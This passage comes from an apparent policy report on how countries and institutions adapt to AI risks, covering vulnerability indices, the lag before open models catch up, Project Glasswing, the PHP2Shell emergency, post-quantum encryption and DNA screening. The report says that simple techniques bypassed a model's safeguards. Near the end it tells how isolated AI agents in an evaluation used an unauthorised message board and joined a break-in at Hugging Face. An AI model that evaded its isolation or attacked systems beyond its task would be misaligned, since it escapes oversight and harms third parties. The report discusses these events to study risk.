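Yohe and Tol suspected that a country's capacity is only as good as its scarcest ingredient. A town with money, engineers and accurate forecasts may still drown if nobody has the authority to order an evacuation. To test this, Tol and Yohe used a formula that allows for different degrees of substitution:

capacity = [Σ αᵢ × Aᵢ^(1 − γ)]^(1/(1 − γ))

Here Aᵢ is the strength of ingredient i, αᵢ is its weight, and γ measures how hard it is to make up for a weak ingredient with a strong one. Vulnerability is the inverse of capacity. If γ is 0, capacity is a weighted average, so strength in any ingredient can make up for weakness in another. If γ is 1, capacity is a geometric mean, so a country that completely lacks one ingredient has no capacity. As γ becomes very large, capacity comes to depend only on the weakest ingredient.

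Their estimate of γ was 0.90 for the number of people affected by natural disasters and 0.60 for infant mortality. A shortage of one ingredient therefore does a lot of damage, but other strengths can partly compensate. For life expectancy, nutrition and sanitation, the data fit a plain average. Tol and Yohe also count the drinking water result as qualified support for the weakest-link hypothesis, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a plain average.

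The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. Take two invented countries preparing for AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure. Country A scores 0.9 out of 1 for money, skills and information but 0.1 for institutions, because no agency can make a water company install a repair. Country B scores 0.6 for all four. With equal weights, their capacities are:

| How ingredients combine | Country A | Country B |
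|---|---|---|
| Plain average (γ = 0) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| As estimated for infant mortality (γ = 0.6) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| As estimated for natural disasters (γ = 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Weakest link only | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The formula also affects what Country A should improve. Under a plain average, raising its money score from 0.9 to 1.0 helps as much as raising its institutions score from 0.1 to 0.2. Under the weakest-link rule, the first change does nothing and the second doubles the country's capacity. The right γ for AI is unknown, but it is probably higher for deliberate attacks than for storms, because attackers look for whatever a country has neglected.

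Tol and Yohe also found, perhaps more importantly, that 24 of the 34 national characteristics they tried had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes, and that the ones that mattered differed from outcome to outcome. They conclude that there is "no such thing as a general adaptive capacity". Crude data may partly explain these results. For example, once they allowed for income, countries with more university students had more people affected by disasters, but it is hard to believe that having more students was the cause.

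Bangladesh shows that a country can be excellent at adapting to one hazard and badly exposed to another. Few countries have done more to protect people from cyclones. But in 2016 hackers broke into its central bank, tried to transfer nearly $1 billion from its account in New York and stole $81 million. Bangladeshi investigators said that the bank had no firewall and connected its computers with second-hand switches that cost about $10 each.

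### How ND-GAIN ranks countries

An index combines many indicators into a single score. The best-known index for climate adaptation comes from the University of Notre Dame's Global Adaptation Initiative (ND-GAIN). More than 2,000 peer-reviewed publications have cited the index, according to ND-GAIN (2025).

The *University of Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative Country Index Technical Report* (Chen, Noble and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that measures countries' vulnerability with 36 indicators, six for each of food, water, health, ecosystems, housing and infrastructure. Within each sector, two indicators cover exposure to climate change, two cover sensitivity and two cover adaptive capacity. Another nine measure readiness, defined as the ability to attract investment and turn it into adaptation.

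Each indicator becomes a number between 0 and 1. If the scale for access to electricity runs from 0% to 100%, a country where 12% of people have electricity gets a vulnerability score of 0.88. The index averages the indicators within each sector and then averages the sectors. The final score is

(readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

Norway ranks first, with a vulnerability of 0.256 and a readiness of 0.791 in the 2023 data, according to ND-GAIN's *Norway* page. Its score is therefore (0.791 − 0.256 + 1) × 50, or 76.8. Climate Adaptation Platform's *Which countries are most and least ready for climate change* lists Chad last. A country with a vulnerability of 0.65 and a readiness of 0.2 (round figures for illustration) would score 27.5. Chad has no coast, so rising seas can't flood it, while Norway has one of the longest coastlines in the world. But only about one person in eight in Chad has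 electricity, and the country has few doctors, few paved roads and a long history of armed conflict.

Critics of such indices often say that the weights are arbitrary. ND-GAIN uses equal weights at each step, but this makes some indicators count much more than others. Economic readiness has only one indicator, so that indicator makes up a third of the readiness score, while each vulnerability indicator makes up a thirty-sixth of the vulnerability score. Going from worst to best on the economic indicator adds 16.7 points to a country's total, compared with 1.4 points for clean drinking water.

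That economic indicator was the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which the bank abandoned in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. ND-GAIN announced in 2025 that it would switch to the bank's replacement for the ranking. ND-GAIN now gives Norway 71.8 for 2024. A five-point fall in one year, in one of the most stable countries in the world, probably reflects the new data more than any change in Norway.

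The index's scores also correlate closely with economic status, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, even though they left out GDP per person to avoid penalising poor countries twice. ND-GAIN therefore publishes an adjusted version, which measures how far each country's score is from the one its income would predict. In ND-GAIN's *Vulnerability, adjusted for GDP*, Kyrgyzstan performs best. Kyrgyzstan is therefore a good place to look for cheap measures that work, although its ranking doesn't mean it is safer than Norway.

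A national average also hides differences within a country. Adger and colleagues defend the national scale because governments set the policies on schools, health care and farming that affect how vulnerable people are across the country. But they warn against combining measures of households, regions and countries, because different processes cause vulnerability at each level. They are also wary of averaging indicators, and would rather rate a country low, middle or high on each one. They think separate scores for separate elements are more useful than a single number.

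Even a good index measures only the potential to adapt. *Testing the reliability of adaptive capacity as a proxy* compared businesses' measured capacity with how they responded to climate disturbances. Capacity predicted which businesses would respond mainly by making a deep change. But effective government, which nearly every index counts as a strength, was associated with less deep change.

### How slowly capacity grows

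Most indices describe the present, but planners also need to know how fast a country with low capacity could catch up. In *Towards scenario representation of adaptive capacity for global climate change assessments* (2023), Marina Andrijevic and colleagues point out that climate models seldom account for differences in capacity between countries or changes over time. They propose indicators that researchers can project under the standard scenarios for how the world may develop this century.

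In an earlier paper, from 2020, Andrijevic and colleagues projected how quickly countries could overcome weak governance. In a scenario of conflict and slow growth, 30% of the world's population would still live in countries with weak governance in 2050. In an optimistic scenario, nearly every country would overcome weak governance by then, but that would still take three decades.

Three decades is barely enough time for climate planners, and with AI the adaptation buffer may last only a year or two. No country will build honest courts, good schools and a competent civil service in that time, but it might manage something narrower, such as a team of engineers who can install urgent repairs at every power station. General capacity is still worth building because it helps against unforeseen hazards, but a government can't count on having it before the next dangerous capability spreads.

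### Ready to gain or ready to withstand

The most widely quoted measure of how prepared countries are for AI is the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the organisation that lends to governments in financial trouble. It averages four components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- digital infrastructure, such as internet access
- human capital and labour market policies, including years of schooling, how easily workers change jobs, and how many people a social safety net covers
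- innovation and links with the world economy
- regulation and ethics, which covers whether laws can adapt to digital business and whether the government can enforce them

The scores the IMF published in June 2024 cover 174 economies. Singapore came first with 0.80. Advanced economies averaged 0.68, emerging economies 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32.

Nearly all of the IMF's index measures how ready a country is to gain from AI. IMF economists used it that way in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), where Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues put preparedness into a model of the world economy and estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The main exceptions are safety nets and labour mobility, which would help people who lost their jobs to AI. But the index doesn't measure whether hospitals keep offline backups or whether a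 country has stockpiled masks.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* was designed to measure a society's ability to withstand harm. It sorts indicators into vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that change the danger over the longer term). The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks.

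| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number of past attacks | Hospital beds; crowding; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; how quickly organisations install repairs | Stockpiles of medicines; training for emergency crews |
| Adaptive capacity | Supply of new specialists; security standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning |

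Widespread internet use counts in opposite directions on the two measures. It raises a country's IMF score because people can use AI, but the framework counts it as a vulnerability because people depend on something that attackers can disrupt. Both are right, and a government that has only the IMF figure could easily see widespread internet use as purely a strength.

A trial on Australia shows how hard it is to fill in such a table. A United Nations agency puts Australia in the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index. Yet in 2024 only 15% of Australian government bodies met the cybersecurity practices required of them, and about 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. One survey found that only two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year. For lack of better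 data, the trial used the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity specialists. The entry for the national plan for chemical and biological incidents is a grade of B-minus assigned by the AI model Claude.

The trial gives no overall score because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable data for other countries. That seems wise, and the specific gaps the trial identified, including the lack of any requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, are more useful to a minister than a ranking. The framework leaves out loss of control to AI systems because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

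Much of the biological data comes from the Global Health Security Index, which can be roughly right on average but badly wrong about the country at the top. In 2019 it rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. But when Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) accounted for unreported deaths and the age of each population, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths.

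### Who creates the risk and who bears it

Africa produces about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but its poorer countries are among the most vulnerable to warming. AI looks similar so far. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable models, but anyone with an internet connection can become a target of cyberattacks. In 2022 criminals shut down Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency.

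The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report on Asia and the Pacific, warns that AI could widen the gap between richer and poorer countries after decades in which it narrowed. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, which made a few countries far richer than the rest. Countries with good power supplies, skills and governments can start using AI quickly, while others lack these basics. The report also describes gaps within countries. Women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, and women's jobs in the region are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's.

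The report is mainly about who benefits from AI, and a country that falls behind in using it doesn't necessarily suffer more harm. A clinic that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to a hacker. But a poor country may still depend heavily on one digital system. Most Kenyan adults use mobile money, so an attack on the payment system could leave them unable to buy food. An engineered virus would also infect people who had never been online.

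Shifting effort from prevention to resilience tends to move risk towards countries with less capacity to adapt, unless richer countries share their defences or pay for defences elsewhere. Suppose the United States could spend a sum either on prevention that cuts the worldwide risk of some attack by a fifth, or on defences that cut its own losses by two fifths. American taxpayers would prefer the defences. Malawi would be better off with prevention, since the American defences might not help it at all, but it has almost no influence over the choice. The climate precedent for richer countries helping the most vulnerable isn't encouraging. ND-GAIN's *News & Social* page cites a finding that adaptation finance for small island states has no significant correlation with how vulnerable they are.

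### Exposed workers in a rich country

National scores are of little use for identifying which people in a country would struggle. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, examined 356 occupations that cover about 96% of American workers. They compared how much of each occupation's work AI could do with how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs. Their measure of adaptive capacity draws on workers' savings and age, how well their skills transfer to other work, and how many jobs are nearby.

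Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Lawyers and software developers, for example, tend to have savings and live in big cities. Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of those studied, are in occupations with high exposure and low capacity. Most of them do clerical and administrative work. About 86% are women, according to a Brookings Institution summary of the research.

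This is much more useful than a list of exposed jobs, because a government can direct help to people who are both likely to need it and unlikely to manage without it. But like the levee built to the height of the last flood, the measure relies on past experience, in this case what helped workers who lost their jobs when most other occupations were still hiring. If AI took over many kinds of office work at once, a lawyer's skills might transfer mainly to other jobs that AI could also do, and savings would help only until they ran out.

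### Sharing early access to defensive AI

At present, the developer mostly decides which defenders get early access to AI that finds software flaws. Anthropic had good reason to start with firms like Apple and Microsoft, because one fix to their software can protect users everywhere. Each extra organisation with access also makes a leak more likely.

Microsoft does not check the software that a small country's tax office wrote for itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 essential systems, 70 running widely used software and 30 running software built locally. Partners with early access repair all the widely used software, but the country's overstretched staff install only half the repairs, protecting 35 systems. Giving the country early access too might let it find and fix the flaws in half the local systems, protecting another 15. Hiring enough engineers to install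 90% of the repairs would protect 28 more of the systems that run widely used software.

The country in this example is shortest of staff, so it would benefit more from people to act on what a model finds than from access to a better model. Better access would do more for a country with good engineers and a lot of locally built software. A regional response centre could hold the access and employ the engineers for several countries too small to do either alone, which would also leave fewer copies of the system to guard. The developer or a government would still have to decide which regions come first, and ranking them by ability to use the technology, as the IMF's index does, would put the most vulnerable last.

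## What the first attempts to adapt to AI show

The examples so far used invented deadlines, as in the example of a hospital network that needs three years to replace its computers. In 2026, defenders had to meet real deadlines, and researchers measured how much time the defenders had.

### How long the buffer lasts

The closest thing to a measurement of Toner's adaptation buffer is the lag between closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. In May, the group had estimated that the lag across all kinds of tasks had averaged four months since January. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Britain's AI Security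 Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag behind closed ones by 4–6 months when the questions are public, but by 8–10 months when they are private. The longer lag may be closer to the truth, since developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen.

The ability to build cyberattacks allows a more direct check. The Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could turn software flaws into sophisticated working attacks without human help. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared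 with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by early September, so the buffer for this capability lasted about five months.

That is much shorter than the year or two that many supporters of delay told Toner they wanted. It could be even shorter for a criminal who manages to misuse a closed model, because developers often start selling closed models before an open equivalent exists.

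### Doublings during a two-year programme

AI models also keep improving while defenders work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

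Suppose a government starts a two-year programme to protect its hospitals when AI models can do tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 6.7 times during the programme, which is roughly a 100-fold increase. The models available at the end will be able to do tasks that take a skilled person about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

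The doubling time estimate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a 10% change either way would put the two-year increase anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. The time horizons themselves are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

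Given the trend in AI time horizons, a defence designed against this year's models will probably face very different ones by the time it is ready. But a hundredfold increase in the horizon doesn't make a model a hundred times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

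Some defences are quick enough for this not to matter much. In April 2026 cPanel, which makes software for managing websites, released fixed versions about 28 hours after confirming a flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Other defences are far slower. Moderna and the British government announced plans for a vaccine factory in June 2022, and it opened in September 2025.

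| Defence | Time | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the cPanel patch | 28 hours | 0.01 |
| Writing an average patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks | 0.1 |
| Developing a new vaccine (the international goal) | 100 days | 0.9 |
| Developing the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine | 11 months | 3 |
| Building the Moderna factory | 39 months | 11 |
| Replacing encryption, from the first new standards to Britain's deadline | 11 years | 37 |

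The figure of 37 doublings isn't meant literally, since a trend like this is unlikely to last 11 years. But a lag of 6–7 months is a little under two doublings, so only the first three defences fit within it. Even these figures exclude the time needed to install a patch or vaccinate a population.

### Early access to AI that finds software flaws

The clearest attempt to use a buffer is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and expected other developers to have similarly capable models soon. So it withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations to search their own software for flaws. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of security professionals before giving them fuller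 access.

Organisations that could repair their own software did well. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free to use and often maintained by volunteers. This went more slowly. By 22 May the figures for serious flaws were:

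| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate of how many it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because maintainers had asked to see them directly. Anthropic said the number of patches was small because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some patches were hard to count, and the people who write patches were already overloaded. Several of them had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

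The numbers had barely improved by autumn, though the first reason should have mattered less by then. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since 8 September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, and the number of duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600.

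VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its comparison is too harsh. Most of the 37,966 findings are unconfirmed leads, and the count leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. Some fixes also seem to be missing from the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects were patched, which is still only about one in eight. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

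There were too few people to check and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but could check only about 6,000 by hand. Business customers using one of its less capable public models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. As with the 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh, warnings were of limited use without the means to act on them.

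Anthropic noticed the problem and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Its new scanning service partly does the reverse, because it can send maintainers findings that no person has checked. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic also merged its schemes into three levels of access for defenders in October.

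Prevention did give defenders time here. Anthropic held its model back, and for about five months few attackers probably had anything comparable. Large companies used that time well, while volunteer maintainers and organisations running neglected software benefited much less. But a developer can delay only its own model. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to trusted partners at first. That restriction lasted about three weeks at most. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

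The attacks that people feared have not clearly followed. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or few of the flaws may have been of much use to criminals. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, so a month without publicly attributed attacks is weak evidence either way.

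Glasswing is still a good example of planned adaptation, since it began before the harm. It suggests that a plan based on early access should also pay for the repairs. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual time for repairs before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, because other people with AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The policy makes an exception for critical infrastructure and other software that nobody can update that quickly.

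### The PHP emergency

The second case involved both planning and improvisation. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them alone because they saw no way to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, showed that attackers could use the bugs to take control of a website's server without a password.

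The team privately told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the flaw, and developers spent months preparing a fix. News of the flaw leaked shortly before they finished. Amazon recorded the first attempted attack on 17 October, and the fixes came out on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale attempts began soon afterwards.

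Website owners had to react within hours. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) records that some took their sites offline until they could install the update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Other owners spent the day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

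By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. Four days later, Whittaker concluded that people had "largely averted" a wave of attacks. That seems right for the first ten days, but it's unclear how much the response helped, since the attacks may have been harder to carry out than people feared. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, because intruders can stay hidden for months.

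Secrecy gave the developers time to write the fix. It helped the owners of ordinary websites less, because they had no fix to install yet and mostly learned of the danger when everyone else did. Taking a site offline helped because it required no knowledge of the flaw and was easy to reverse. A newspaper can go offline for an afternoon, but a hospital or a payment system may not be able to.

The fixes covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run older versions. The owners of those servers had to upgrade first, unless a supplier adapted the fix for them. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

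A similar emergency in July shows how better preparation can speed up a response. WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, published a patch for a critical flaw, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Appeals to website owners could not have worked that fast, but WordPress could force the update onto affected sites automatically, using a mechanism built years earlier.

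Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the security company's paying customers got an extra defence against the attack on the day of the patch, while users of its free service were due to get it 30 days later. If attacks start within 90 minutes, free users must rely almost entirely on the automatic update during that wait.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

The move to new encryption began long before AI was involved. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. NIST, the American standards agency, started looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three in August 2024. Britain's cybersecurity agency wants organisations to finish switching to this "post-quantum" encryption by 2035.

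Progress depends on who has to act. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum encryption. Most of those users had done nothing, because companies such as Google had turned it on in their browsers. The change is much slower for banks with old internal systems and for electricity meters with encryption built into their chips.

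On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of mathematical results that an internal AI model had found about lattices, the structures that two of the three new standards depend on. Three papers support the security of some lattice methods, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack on related problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the new standards. It expected the attack to improve but still advised everyone to continue the switch. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

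The other findings are unpublished and concern encryption already in use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), these findings led American officials to urge a faster switch, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

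By then, planning had clearly helped. Officials who wanted people to abandon the old encryption could point to finished replacements, which they couldn't have done in 2015. NIST had also prepared for the possibility that lattice-based methods would prove weak. Its third standard uses different mathematics, and in 2025 it chose another method, HQC, as a backup. Few of the AI defences in the other cases have such a backup.

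But planning didn't make organisations switch quickly. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is too late if the time its data must stay secret, plus the time it needs to switch, is longer than the time until somebody can break the old encryption. Encrypted messages are at risk before then because an eavesdropper can store them and read them later.

No later improvement in encryption can protect messages that someone has already stored. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and the hospital needs 5 years to switch to new encryption. If the old encryption fails in 12 years, an eavesdropper will be able to read records sent in the last 3 years before the switch while they are still sensitive. If AI brings the failure forward to 8 years from now, the eavesdropper will be able to read still-sensitive records from the whole 5 years before the switch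 and from the past 2 years.

The restrictions on the findings are too new for anyone to tell whether they have gained useful time. They will probably work only until someone else makes the same discoveries. If rivals catch up as quickly as GLM-5.3 did, secrecy will last about five months, while Britain expects the switch to take nine more years. That delay could still protect the most important systems if their owners act at once.

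Secrecy also prevents most outsiders, such as banks, small countries' governments and independent cryptographers, from judging the danger. Shafi Goldwasser, another leading cryptographer, argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies. This is a good argument against a long pause but a weaker one against a short delay, which is useful even if the discovery eventually spreads.

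### DNA screening

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an older and slower attempt at adaptation. Suppliers that make DNA to order for laboratories can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to make both checks. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the market. The American government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

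Voluntary screening left large gaps. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the FBI's approval to send disguised orders to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them.

The United States then tried to use its purchasing power. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed binding rules that December. At the end of 2025, more than 15 years after the first American guidance, suppliers in most countries could still legally skip screening.

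Screening software has improved much faster than the rules. In October 2023, a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The team privately told the software's makers, several of whom released improvements. When the team published its results in *Science* in October 2025, the updated programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins that were most likely to work. The team also limited access to the most sensitive data.

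As with PHP, restricting a finding gave specialists time to fix the problem before it was widely known. But the fix doesn't help at suppliers that don't screen, and because attackers look for those gaps, covering 80% of the market gives much less than 80% of the protection. Governments already had the technology and years of warning, and screening was cheap, but they left it voluntary for most of that time.

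### Limits of the evidence

Four cases are too few to show how often adaptation to AI succeeds. All four also became public because somebody found the weakness and reported it, so a successful attack that nobody noticed would be missing. Nobody can say how many attacks Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview prevented, because nobody knows how many would have happened if the company had released it to everyone in April.

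The three recent cases also all involve software and encryption, where AI helps defenders as well as attackers and a repair can be copied almost for free. That makes them a poor guide to pandemics. People could identify the weaknesses and at least begin to fix them before a catastrophe, so these cases don't test a hard limit to adaptation either.

The first attempts to adapt to AI show least about losing control of it. The closest recent event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

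People could investigate that break-in afterwards and change how they run such tests, as they would after any other security failure. It is a useful warning, but it can't show whether people could recover from a more capable system that hid what it was doing or stopped them from intervening. It also shows that a buffer can't cover every danger, because these agents did the damage from inside their developer's own test, and no release schedule could have given Hugging Face time to prepare.
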